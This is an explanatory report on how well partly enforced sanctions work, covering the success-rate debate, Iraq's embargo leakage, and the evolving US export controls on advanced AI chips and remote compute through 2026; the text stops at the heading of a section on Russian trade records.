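# How well international sanctions work when they are only partly enforced, and what that implies for restricting AI chips and computing power

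## Background: sanctions, export controls and limits on compute

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a state, or a group of states, places on its economic dealings with another state. The side that imposes them is the sender and the side that faces them is the target. Senders may want to coerce the target into changing a policy, constrain what it can do, or signal that it has broken a norm. Export controls are similar restrictions that require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, or to sell them to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. An international ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train AI would go further, but it is so far only a proposal. People find ways around restrictions like these, so anyone designing or judging one needs a rough idea of how much gets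 through and whether the remaining effect is worth having.

Sanctions have become more numerous and narrower. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, put the number of programmes in force at about 600 in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier. Complete trade bans covered 3% of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but have covered less than 0.1% since 2003. So the evidence on complete bans comes from a small number of cases, several of them decades old.

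### Who decides, who obeys and who enforces

| Instrument | What it is | Who decides | Who must obey | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive sanctions | A ban on most trade and finance with a whole country, usually with exceptions for food and medicine | The UN Security Council, or a government or the EU under its own law | All UN members if the Council decides; otherwise people and firms under the sender's jurisdiction | National customs services, financial regulators and prosecutors |
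| Targeted sanctions | Measures against named people, firms, goods or sectors instead of a whole economy | The same bodies | The same parties, though most of the work falls on banks, insurers and shippers | The same authorities; in the US chiefly the Treasury Department |
| Export control | A rule that certain goods or technology may not go abroad, or to certain buyers, without a licence | A national government; in the US the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department | Exporters, and anyone abroad who passes the goods on | The licensing agency, customs and prosecutors, with help from governments abroad |
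| Compute limit | An agreed ceiling on the chips a party may hold or the compute it may use to train AI, binding on every party | The governments that sign | Those same governments, and the developers on their territory | Each party at home, plus whatever inspection the parties agree on |

The UN Security Council can bind every member state, but it relies on each government to write its decisions into national law and enforce them, which some do better than others. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, claims authority over American goods after they leave the country and over many foreign goods that depend on American technology, so a US rule can bind a factory in Taiwan. No compute limit is in force anywhere. Such a limit would differ from sanctions and export controls because the states enforcing it would be capping their own chips rather than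 restricting an outside target.

### What full enforcement would take

For a ban to work completely, every government on the target's trade routes would have to adopt it and intend to enforce it. Every firm would have to know who its customers sell to. Customs officers at every border would have to inspect enough cargo to find mislabelled goods, and every bank would have to recognise and refuse payments for banned goods, even when they passed through a chain of shell companies. They would all have to keep doing this for as long as the ban lasted.

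No sanctions regime has come close to full enforcement. A ban makes goods scarce in the target country, which raises their price and makes it worth the risk for someone to supply them, so better enforcement also increases the reward for evasion. Neighbouring countries may depend on trade with the target, and rival powers may want the ban to fail. Enforcement also uses up the sender's staff time, money and goodwill. Governments therefore resort to selective enforcement, pursuing some known violations and tolerating others, or suspending a rule for some parties.

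Leakage is the restricted goods or money that reach the target anyway, by routes that are illegal or that the authorities tolerate. For chips, the important form is diversion, in which a seller lawfully sells to one buyer and the goods end up with a forbidden one. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that smuggled servers travel through third countries and intermediary companies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, once remarked that the company's newest system weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack, but that size does not prevent smuggling by these routes. Outsiders can only estimate the detection rate, which is the share of all violations, by quantity, that ever becomes known.

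Sanctions can also stop business that they permit, because banks and firms that fear penalties often refuse it. This is called overcompliance. After the first chip rules of 2022, one commenter warned BIS that smaller companies would "over-comply" because they could not understand the text. BIS did not accept that the rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified them.

Even a willing enforcer is slow, partly because it depends on others. MeriTalk reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the site that June with Singaporean authorities, but the company was not added to a US trade blacklist until late November 2026. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot carry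 out such an inspection alone, but it can punish the company if the host government blocks one. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) sets out the procedure. After 60 days without a check, the company goes on an "Unverified List", and a further 60-day process can move it to the Entity List, the main blacklist.

### The main sanctions regimes

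Much of what scholars know about partly enforced restrictions comes from eight regimes, and they differ most in how many states had to obey.

The UN backed four of them. The first was against Rhodesia (today's Zimbabwe), whose white-minority government broke away from Britain in 1965. The Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions in 1966 and a near-total trade ban in 1968, which lasted until 1979 although neighbouring South Africa ignored it. Iraq was under a near-total embargo from August 1990, days after it invaded Kuwait, until 2003, though from 1996 it could sell oil to buy food and medicine. The Council imposed a similar ban on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) in 1992 over the war in Bosnia and suspended it in 1995. Unusually, foreign customs officers helped to police the neighbouring countries' borders. North Korea has faced UN sanctions since its first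 nuclear test in 2006, and by the end of 2017 they covered most of its exports.

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on which technology not to sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty behind it, and each member did its own enforcing. Of the eight, it looks most like today's chip controls. The measures against Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also rest on a coalition, which includes the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan, while China and India have stayed out. The measures include a freeze on central-bank reserves, a cap on the price of Russian oil and a ban on selling Russia many kinds of electronics.

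The United States sanctions Cuba nearly alone, since most of the world trades with the island despite the US embargo, which dates from the early 1960s. US sanctions on Iran date from 1979. The UN added its own from 2006 until the nuclear agreement of 2015, and again from 2025.

### Why AI depends on a few chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying enormous tables of numbers, which developers do on specialised processors that perform many multiplications at once. They typically link thousands of these processors and run them for weeks or months. Weaker chips can do the same arithmetic, but a developer needs more of them, along with more electricity and more networking to coordinate them. Chip controls therefore mainly raise the cost of a given amount of AI, or reduce the amount a country can afford, without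 making AI impossible.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a common unit for adding up different chips. One H100e is the processing capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. BIS uses its own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The later H200 has the same processing speed but more and faster memory. Blackwell is the generation after these chips, and Vera Rubin is Nvidia's newest.

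Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those sold on the open market, AMD is its main American rival, and Google designs its own. None of the three manufactures its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the fast memory they need comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. Chip factories rely on machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced ones. Japanese and American firms, including Tokyo Electron, supply much of the other equipment. China has its own designs, including Huawei's Ascend chips, but its factories don't have ASML's best machines.

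Advanced AI chips come from a supply chain that runs through a handful of US partners, whereas oil or chrome can come from many countries. This gives a country imposing restrictions control it has seldom had over other goods. That control weakens once the chips leave the factory, as server makers, resellers and cloud companies move them into data centres in dozens of countries.

### The US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

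BIS announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required exporters to get a licence to send the most advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China. They also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. BIS would refuse licences by default for Chinese-owned factories above set technical levels (for logic chips, the 16- or 14-nanometre generation).

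The 2022 threshold combined a chip's processing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with special models for China that had the same processing power but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, ended that by rewriting the threshold. It also extended the controls to more countries, including parts of the Middle East, though BIS would lean towards approving licences for most of them. Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, now needed a licence to obtain the chips anywhere in the world. In the same document, BIS defended introducing the 2022 controls quickly, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

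In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, capped exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule, objecting that it burdened companies and offended dozens of countries. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

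That left a good deal unclear. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that the 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in China had stayed in force throughout, even for their subsidiaries elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The bigger gap was remote access, which means renting the processing power of chips that stay in another country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules because nothing is sent to the user. Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent the best chips, even though they could not lawfully buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the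 top importers of AI chips, though it says some of those chips probably went on to China as well.

Meanwhile the administration loosened the ban on direct sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, BIS decides case by case on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes that test and Blackwell fails it. The conditions are fairly elaborate:

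- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers for unauthorised remote use.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips already abroad and for Chinese companies' operations outside China.

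The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100e. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and the rule also covers operators that take on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

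The same rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

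Its legal basis is open to dispute. BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered some remote use, such as when a Chinese company takes more than half of a data centre's compute, and invites violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS had also lobbied for a separate law, the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that it once doubted its authority. The bill passed the House of Representatives in January 2026 and then stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

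Congress may soon change the rules again. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three bills for the annual defence authorisation act, which has passed every year for half a century. None is law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, first by negotiation with allies and then, if necessary, without their agreement. Nvidia has said that it no longer sells the H200 to China, even under licence.

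The third bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns location verification, meaning any method of confirming which country or site a chip is in after sale. It would have the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, so periodic audits could replace any signal from the chip itself.

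## Deciding what a restriction is for and how to score it

The United States has rewritten its chip rules several times since 2022, often because buyers or sellers had found a way around the previous version. Whether that makes the controls a failure depends on what they are for. A restriction meant to coerce has failed if the target never changes its policy, however few goods get through. A restriction meant only to constrain can succeed even if the target concedes nothing, as long as the target ends up able to do less than it otherwise could. A restriction meant to signal may achieve most of its purpose on the day it is announced.

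Biersteker and van Bergeijk's *How and When Do Sanctions Work?* describes constraint as raising the cost of what the target is doing, or forcing it into expensive changes of strategy and supply. The paper also points out that the audience for a signal includes other governments that might be tempted to act as the target has, and that a sender makes its signal more convincing by accepting costs of its own. One measure can serve several aims. An embargo that keeps weapons from a rebel army constrains it directly, and may eventually coerce it by making a negotiated peace look better than fighting on.

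Most published success rates for sanctions measure coercion, either alone or combined with other aims. People cite these rates when discussing every kind of restriction, so it matters how researchers calculated them.

### Forty successes or five

The best-known data set comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, now in its third edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). The second edition, from 1990, covered 115 cases since 1914. The book gives each case two scores from 1 to 4. The first rates the policy result, from failure to full success as the sender saw it. The second rates the contribution sanctions made to that result, from none (or a harmful one) to a significant one. The book multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success.

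Since the marks are whole numbers, a case can only reach 9 by scoring at least 3 on both. A complete victory to which sanctions made a minor contribution therefore fails with 4 × 2 = 8, while a partial victory with a "modest" contribution passes with 3 × 3 = 9. By this method, 40 of the 115 cases were successes. The authors put the rate at 34%, but their count includes a few cases twice. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, calls these standards "tolerant". His update to 2014 covers 224 episodes and finds the same overall rate, but the rates for particular goals have changed considerably.

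| Goal of the sanctions | Successes, 1990 edition | Successes, 2014 update |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 17 of 51 (33%) | 23 of 46 (50%) |
| Destabilising or changing a government | 11 of 21 (52%) | 29 of 90 (32%) |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Impairing military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Other major change of policy | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
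| All | 41 of 120 (34%) | 76 of 224 (34%) |

Part of the change comes from new cases. For example, the category for changing a government now includes many campaigns for democracy since the Cold War. But several categories are so small that a few judgements can shift their results, and the steady one-third figure averages very different efforts.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, the sender threatened or imposed sanctions before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. He attributed 18 of the other cases to force, including conquest, military threats and foreign-sponsored coups. In eight he found no meaningful concession. Another six were trade disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property,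 and he judged the last three impossible to decide.

Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The Indian army conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948. In 1925 the League of Nations decided against economic sanctions on Greece and threatened it with warships instead. Three of the five successes that Pape kept were small: the Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, El Salvador agreed not to release three men convicted of killing Americans, and Canada left its embassy in Tel Aviv. South Korea's cancellation of a nuclear reprocessing plant and Nepal's promise not to buy Chinese weapons were more substantial, but he had doubts about the role sanctions played in either. He also removed 30 entries from the full list as wartime disruption, trade disputes, strategic embargoes or double counting, which leaves five successes in 85 cases, or 6%.

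Rhodesia is more open to argument. Pape credits the guerrilla war with ending white rule there, because sanctions did little harm to the economy for ten years and the government sought terms only after the guerrillas had gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. But a government fighting a war under an embargo faces both pressures at once, and his test gives all the credit to the stronger one. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who helped compile the original data set, replied that she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

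Elliott and Pape were largely answering different questions. Elliott's is useful for a government that will combine sanctions with other pressure, and Pape's for one that hopes to avoid force altogether. For either question, the underlying evidence is thinner than the percentages suggest. Jentleson (2000) complains in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* that the original scores rest on limited and often selective evidence, mostly from secondary sources. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* reanalyzed the same data and found that most of the relationships behind the book's policy advice were not statistically significant.

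The data also contain little information on leakage. Hufbauer and colleagues scored how much other countries cooperated with the sender, but they did not count smuggling as outside help for the target, because they regard it as part of every episode. Even their top score for cooperation allows for significant leakage through neutral countries. The one-third figure is therefore already a success rate for leaky sanctions, and it cannot be used to estimate how much better tighter ones would have done.

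The nearest available substitute is the damage to the target's economy, and the two sides disagree about that too. Excluding Iraq as an extreme case, Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national product in successful cases and 1.6% in failures. Pape found no significant relationship in his recoded data, though he would have struggled to detect one with only five clear successes. Iraq is better evidence for his view, since it lost 48% of its national product for more than five years and still did not give way. More damage probably helps somewhat, but a sender can't count on winning a major concession by enforcing sanctions more tightly.

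### Threats that never became sanctions

A target that is willing to give way has good reason to do so as soon as it faces a credible threat, before sanctions do it any harm. The sender then has no need to impose them. So the sanctions researchers can observe are mostly against targets that had already decided to hold out.

Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets with sanctions and 40 give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of those eventually concede. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20%, although the sender got its way in 52 of the 100 cases.

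Drezner (2011), in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, reviews the statistical work and concludes that economic coercion appears to work better when threatened than when imposed. Felbermayr and colleagues see a hint of this in the historical pattern, and suggest that large countries used to get their way with small ones by threats alone. Before the 1970s, senders were, if anything, slightly less likely to sanction countries much smaller than themselves, but since the 1990s they have been more likely to. Individual cases are harder to judge. Hufbauer credits threats with dissuading South Korea and Taiwan from seeking nuclear weapons in the 1970s, while Pape counts Taiwan as a failure because it went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop.

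Morgan, Bapat and Krustev built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data set (TIES) to cover threats of sanctions as well as sanctions themselves. They code each case by how it ended, including whether the target made a total or partial concession or the two sides negotiated a settlement. According to Drezner, they found concessions in 30% of cases and settlements in another 25%. The success rate is therefore 30% or 55%, depending on whether settlements count as successes.

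The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its compilers rely on the sender's own account of the result, taken from public documents and official announcements, to classify each case as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or still in force. Felbermayr and colleagues report that of 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success, 15% failed, 5% ended in a settlement and about 40% are still in force. Excluding the unfinished cases raises the success rate to about two-thirds.

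That figure is very generous. A government that wants to end an old sanction has good reason to say it worked, and the paper itself advises caution about such declarations. The figure also leaves out unfinished cases, which include many of the stubborn ones. The classification records why a sanction ended, not how much the sanction contributed to that outcome. The database also suits measures like chip controls poorly. It sorts cases by nine objectives, including promoting democracy, preventing a war and stopping terrorism, but limiting what a rival can build is not among them, unless it falls under "other".

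*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), a guide for policymakers from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce "some meaningful behavioral change" about 40% of the time. Both that figure and one as low as 6% are defensible, depending on how strictly success is defined.

How much weight a policymaker should give successful threats depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to threaten sanctions should count them. Once a threat has failed, the lower success rate for imposed sanctions is the relevant one. If the aim is to constrain the target, a threat can do harm because the target may use the warning to stockpile, as BIS argued about the 2022 chip rules. Chip controls therefore have no uncounted successful threats that would improve their record.

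### Scoring each aim separately

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of researchers who study UN sanctions, avoided some of these problems by assessing separately how well the UN's targeted sanctions coerced, constrained and signalled. The researchers also divided the sanctions into episodes, so that a long-running case could have a different result in each phase. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that sanctions were effective about 10% of the time at coercing a change in behaviour and about 27% of the time at constraining or signalling.

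This is the best evidence that constraint is an easier aim than coercion, but at 27% it still failed nearly three times out of four. The figure is also not a forecast for chips. The consortium studied measures that bind every UN member, and the targets included terrorist financiers and people whom the Security Council held responsible for war crimes in Angola and Liberia. China has a veto in the Security Council and will never face sanctions of that kind.

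It is also hard to decide what counts as constraint. Almost any restriction burdens the target somewhat, so if any burden counts, a restriction meant to constrain will almost never fail. Pape raised this objection against the political scientist David Baldwin, who had argued in the 1980s that penalizing a target for defiance is already a partial success. Jentleson, who is more sympathetic to sanctions, also wants researchers to set a threshold, so that a trace of effect does not automatically count in a policy's favour. For chips, the threshold might be that Chinese developers reach a given scale of training at least a year later than they otherwise would. Whoever sets it should do so before looking at the results.

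### Iraq under all three aims

Iraq was the most heavily sanctioned country of the 1990s, and scholars still disagree about whether the sanctions worked, partly because the governments imposing them had several goals.

**Coercion.** The first purpose of the UN embargo was to get Iraq out of Kuwait. In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that it would probably succeed but might take one or two years. The American-led coalition drove Iraq out by force early in 1991, before that time had passed. The embargo failed to achieve its first purpose, although nobody can know whether it would have succeeded with another year.

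After the war the Council kept the embargo but now demanded that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, along with missiles that could fly further than 150 kilometres. Once Iraq had done so, the Council would lift the ban on Iraqi oil. *The 2004 Roundtable on UN Sanctions against Iraq* (Wallensteen, Staibano and Eriksson, 2005) summarises a meeting of officials and scholars with experience of what followed. Several participants thought the offer, together with Iraq's fear of another attack, had worked for a time. Iraq gave up a great deal between 1994 and 1996, and by 1997 a large part of its illegal weapons capacity was gone.

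In March 1997, however, the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons alone. She also made it fairly clear that she did not expect Saddam Hussein ever to meet the conditions for ending them. According to participants at the meeting, this took away Iraq's reason to cooperate, and Iraq later suspended all cooperation with the inspectors. As an attempt to bring down Saddam Hussein, the sanctions failed completely, since he was still in power when the United States invaded in 2003.

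**Constraint.** After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces searched for weapons of mass destruction and found none. George Lopez and David Cortright, two scholars of sanctions, argued in 2004 that this was because the policy of the previous twelve years had worked. According to Brown and Titone's *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*, the two credit sanctions with getting Iraq to accept inspections and make concessions over its border with Kuwait, and with preventing it from rebuilding its army after the Gulf War and importing vital materials for banned weapons.

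The embargo had this effect even though it was only partly enforced. Iraq earned illicit income throughout, but by an estimate that Drezner cites, it still lost between $175 billion and $250 billion in possible oil revenue, which it therefore could not spend on its army. A multinational naval force also stopped and checked more than 10,000 shipments in ten years, according to one participant in the meeting that Wallensteen and colleagues describe. Specialised equipment was harder to smuggle past these checks than ordinary goods, because few firms made it and inspectors were looking for it.

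The obvious objection is that other measures produced this result. Coalition bombing wrecked much of Iraq's industry in 1991, inspectors then found and destroyed weapons, and American and British aircraft kept patrolling the country. Even the participants who thought well of the sanctions said they played a supporting role to the inspections.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Iraq had an opportunity to rearm in those four years but did not rebuild the banned programmes, which suggests that the embargo mattered in its own right. This is only a partial test, because the air patrols continued and Saddam Hussein may have held back for fear of another war. At most, the evidence supports the claim that a leaky embargo, backed by force and for most of the period by inspections, kept a medium-sized state from rearming. Nobody has isolated the embargo's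 share of that effect.

Under the scoring method of Hufbauer and colleagues, this uncertainty can decide whether a case counts as a success or a failure. Suppose that a scorer gives the containment of Iraq full marks for the result. The case is a success if the scorer thinks the sanctions made a modest contribution (4 × 3 = 12), but a failure if the contribution looks minor (4 × 2 = 8). Informed people could easily differ by one point. Hufbauer and colleagues place an Iraq episode among the partial successes, while noting the part that military enforcement of the no-fly zones played.

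**Signalling.** In 1990 nearly every country joined the embargo, though it was expensive for many of them, and this condemned Iraq's conquest of Kuwait about as clearly as economic measures can. The message became less clear over the years as reports of child deaths turned public opinion against the sanctions and, Drezner notes, Baghdad shifted much of the blame to the UN. Signalling and constraint conflicted here, because the embargo had to last for years to keep Iraq weak, and every extra year damaged the senders' reputation.

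### The aim and the baseline for chip controls

Chip controls are meant to constrain. Under the American rules, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies and, since November 2026, to any data centre they know will provide those companies with a large amount of compute. The rules do not cap the total compute Chinese companies may rent, and they include no condition that China could meet to have the licence requirements lifted. Pape calls this kind of measure a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military capabilities. He left strategic embargoes out of his count, reasoning that a measure with no condition attached cannot coerce. The very low success rate he found therefore has no bearing on chip controls.

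Hufbauer and colleagues count CoCom, and a parallel embargo on China called ChinCom, among the attempts to impair military potential. This goal is the closest in their data to that of chip controls, and the 2014 update records 10 successes in 32 episodes (31%). But the category also includes both world wars and the sanctions on Iraq, so the success rate is a poor guide to what a peacetime embargo can achieve by itself.

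The Iraq case is more useful for understanding how sanctions constrain a country than for estimating how likely they are to succeed. The embargo worked best where Iraq needed specialised goods that it could not make and that few suppliers sold. Advanced AI chips fit that description better than almost anything Iraq wanted. But the United States has no inspectors inside Chinese data centres and no aircraft patrolling above them. China can also afford smugglers' prices while it develops its own chips.

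A government may also be tempted to use the controls for bargaining, by offering to relax them in return for a concession. Iraq shows why this conflicts with using them to constrain the target. To coerce a target, the sender has to convince it that the restriction will end if it complies, but constraining it means keeping the restriction in place whatever it does. Chinese officials have no reason to concede anything if they believe the controls are permanent, but China gets the compute if American officials trade the controls away.

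A restriction meant to constrain its target should be judged against what the target would have had without it. For chip controls, that means comparing the compute Chinese developers can use now with what they could have used by the same date if Nvidia and others had been free to sell to them. If the baseline were zero, a single smuggled chip would make the controls a failure. China's compute in 2022 is also a poor baseline, because it would probably have grown under almost any policy as chips improved and companies built data centres.

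The first of those quantities includes chips sold under licence, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and Chinese-made chips. Licensed H200s do not count as leakage, but they add to China's compute. The second quantity is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how much Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. An analyst also cannot simply add the missing imports to today's Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips from Huawei if Nvidia's best products had been freely available, so some of Huawei's output is a result of the controls.

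Whether the controls are worth having depends on more than the size of the reduction. Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that someone choosing a policy needs to know not only whether sanctions "work" but how effective they are likely to be, at what cost, and how they compare with the alternatives. For chips, the alternatives include open sales, a higher performance threshold, tighter controls on chipmaking machines, and more spending on enforcing the current rules. A control that halves China's compute but alienates the allies who have to enforce it could be a worse choice than one that cuts it by a third and keeps their support.

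## Measuring leakage in trade sanctions

To compare what a target obtained under a restriction with what it would otherwise have had, researchers need to estimate how much got through. Smugglers hide their trade, and governments that tolerate it rarely publish figures. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as the money a target earned, the shipments other countries recorded, or the foreign parts inside its weapons, and each of these shows only part of the leakage.

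### Auditing Iraq's illicit income

The most thorough audit of a sanctioned government's finances concerns Iraq. Under the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in December 1996, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled account that Iraq could use only for approved purposes. Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers, so it could demand secret payments from them. It also sold oil outside the programme. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up an Independent Inquiry Committee to investigate, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank.

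The committee had records that few investigators get, because Iraqi ministries handed over ledgers, contracts, internal letters and bank statements after Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003. In September 2005 the committee estimated Iraq's illicit income under sanctions at $12.8 billion. About $11 billion came from oil sold outside the programme, mostly under formal agreements with the governments of Jordan, Syria and Turkey. The other $1.8 billion came from inside the programme, with $229 million from surcharges on oil and about $1.6 billion from kickbacks paid by companies selling humanitarian goods.

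The surcharges are among the more reliable parts of this total, because Iraq's state oil company kept a ledger of them and the committee matched more than 98% of the listed payments to bank documents and embassy receipts. Buyers paid over $52 million in cash at the Iraqi embassy in Moscow alone.

The records of kickbacks were much less complete. Most of this money came from "after-sales-service fees", usually 10% of a contract's value, for services that Iraq never provided. The committee had evidence of such fees on 3,499 of the 6,786 relevant contracts. It calculated an average rate of 10.2%, assumed that Iraq had demanded the same on the remaining contracts, and allowed for suppliers paying only about 84% of what Iraq asked. The resulting estimate was $1.06 billion, but the committee had records of payment for only $198 million.

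The committee compared records of oil sales outside the programme with production. Iraq produced 7.33 billion barrels between 1991 and 2003. It used 1.46 billion at home, pumped 1.59 billion back into the ground and sold 3.43 billion through the programme. That left about 858 million barrels, or 12% of production, available for smuggling. The recorded sales of $11 billion work out at roughly $13 a barrel, which is plausible because Iraq sold this oil at a discount. However, the production and sales figures both came from Iraqi oil officials, and Jordan, Turkey and Syria declined to supply their own.

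Other published totals for Iraq differ widely, mainly because they count different things. The Independent Inquiry Committee's final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), counts only surcharges and kickbacks inside the programme, which total $1.8 billion. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, also counted oil sold outside the programme and estimated $10.9 billion. That total is almost the same as the committee's figure for outside sales alone, but only by coincidence.

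| Source of income, in billions of dollars | Independent Inquiry Committee | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sold to Jordan | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| Oil sold to Syria | 3.13 | 2.8 |
| Oil sold to Turkey | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Sales to Egypt and private buyers | 1.08 | about 1.3 (the remainder) |
| Surcharges and kickbacks inside the programme | 1.81 | 1.7 |
| Total | 12.8 | 10.9 |

Jordan accounts for $1.6 billion of the $1.9 billion gap. The Iraq Survey Group lacked complete Iraqi records of Iraq's trade with Jordan and estimated some years from announced trade levels and Iraq's debts to Jordan. The committee later obtained a summary of sales from the state oil company, so its higher figure is probably more accurate.

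In *Briefing by Paul A. Volcker*, Volcker (2005) told the US Senate that Iraq earned $2.6 billion by manipulating the programme and over $10 billion by exporting oil outside it. But in his committee's own table, $2.6 billion is what Iraq earned from Jordan before the programme began, and $10.2 billion is all its illicit income once the programme was running. Volcker appears to have described a division by date as a division by source.

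Estimates by American officials were further apart. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More Oil-Food Deception Detailed*, a Senate subcommittee's estimate was about double the $10.1 billion from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The inquiry later rejected some items in earlier estimates, including supposed profits from buying substandard goods, because they lacked evidence.

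An audit of a target's income shows what it could afford but reveals little about what it bought. The Iraq Survey Group found that the budget of Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which handled much of the illicit buying, grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. That growth suggests the money mattered, but it does not show which goods arrived. Iraq's illicit income equaled about 5–7% of the $175–250 billion in lost oil revenue that Drezner cites.

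The method also depends on access to the target's accounts. The committee published its estimate two years after the sanctions had ended, too late to improve them. Some of the trade was never secret. Volcker said the Security Council and the UN Secretariat had both learned of the sales to Iraq's neighbours and tolerated them.

### Comparing trade records for Russia

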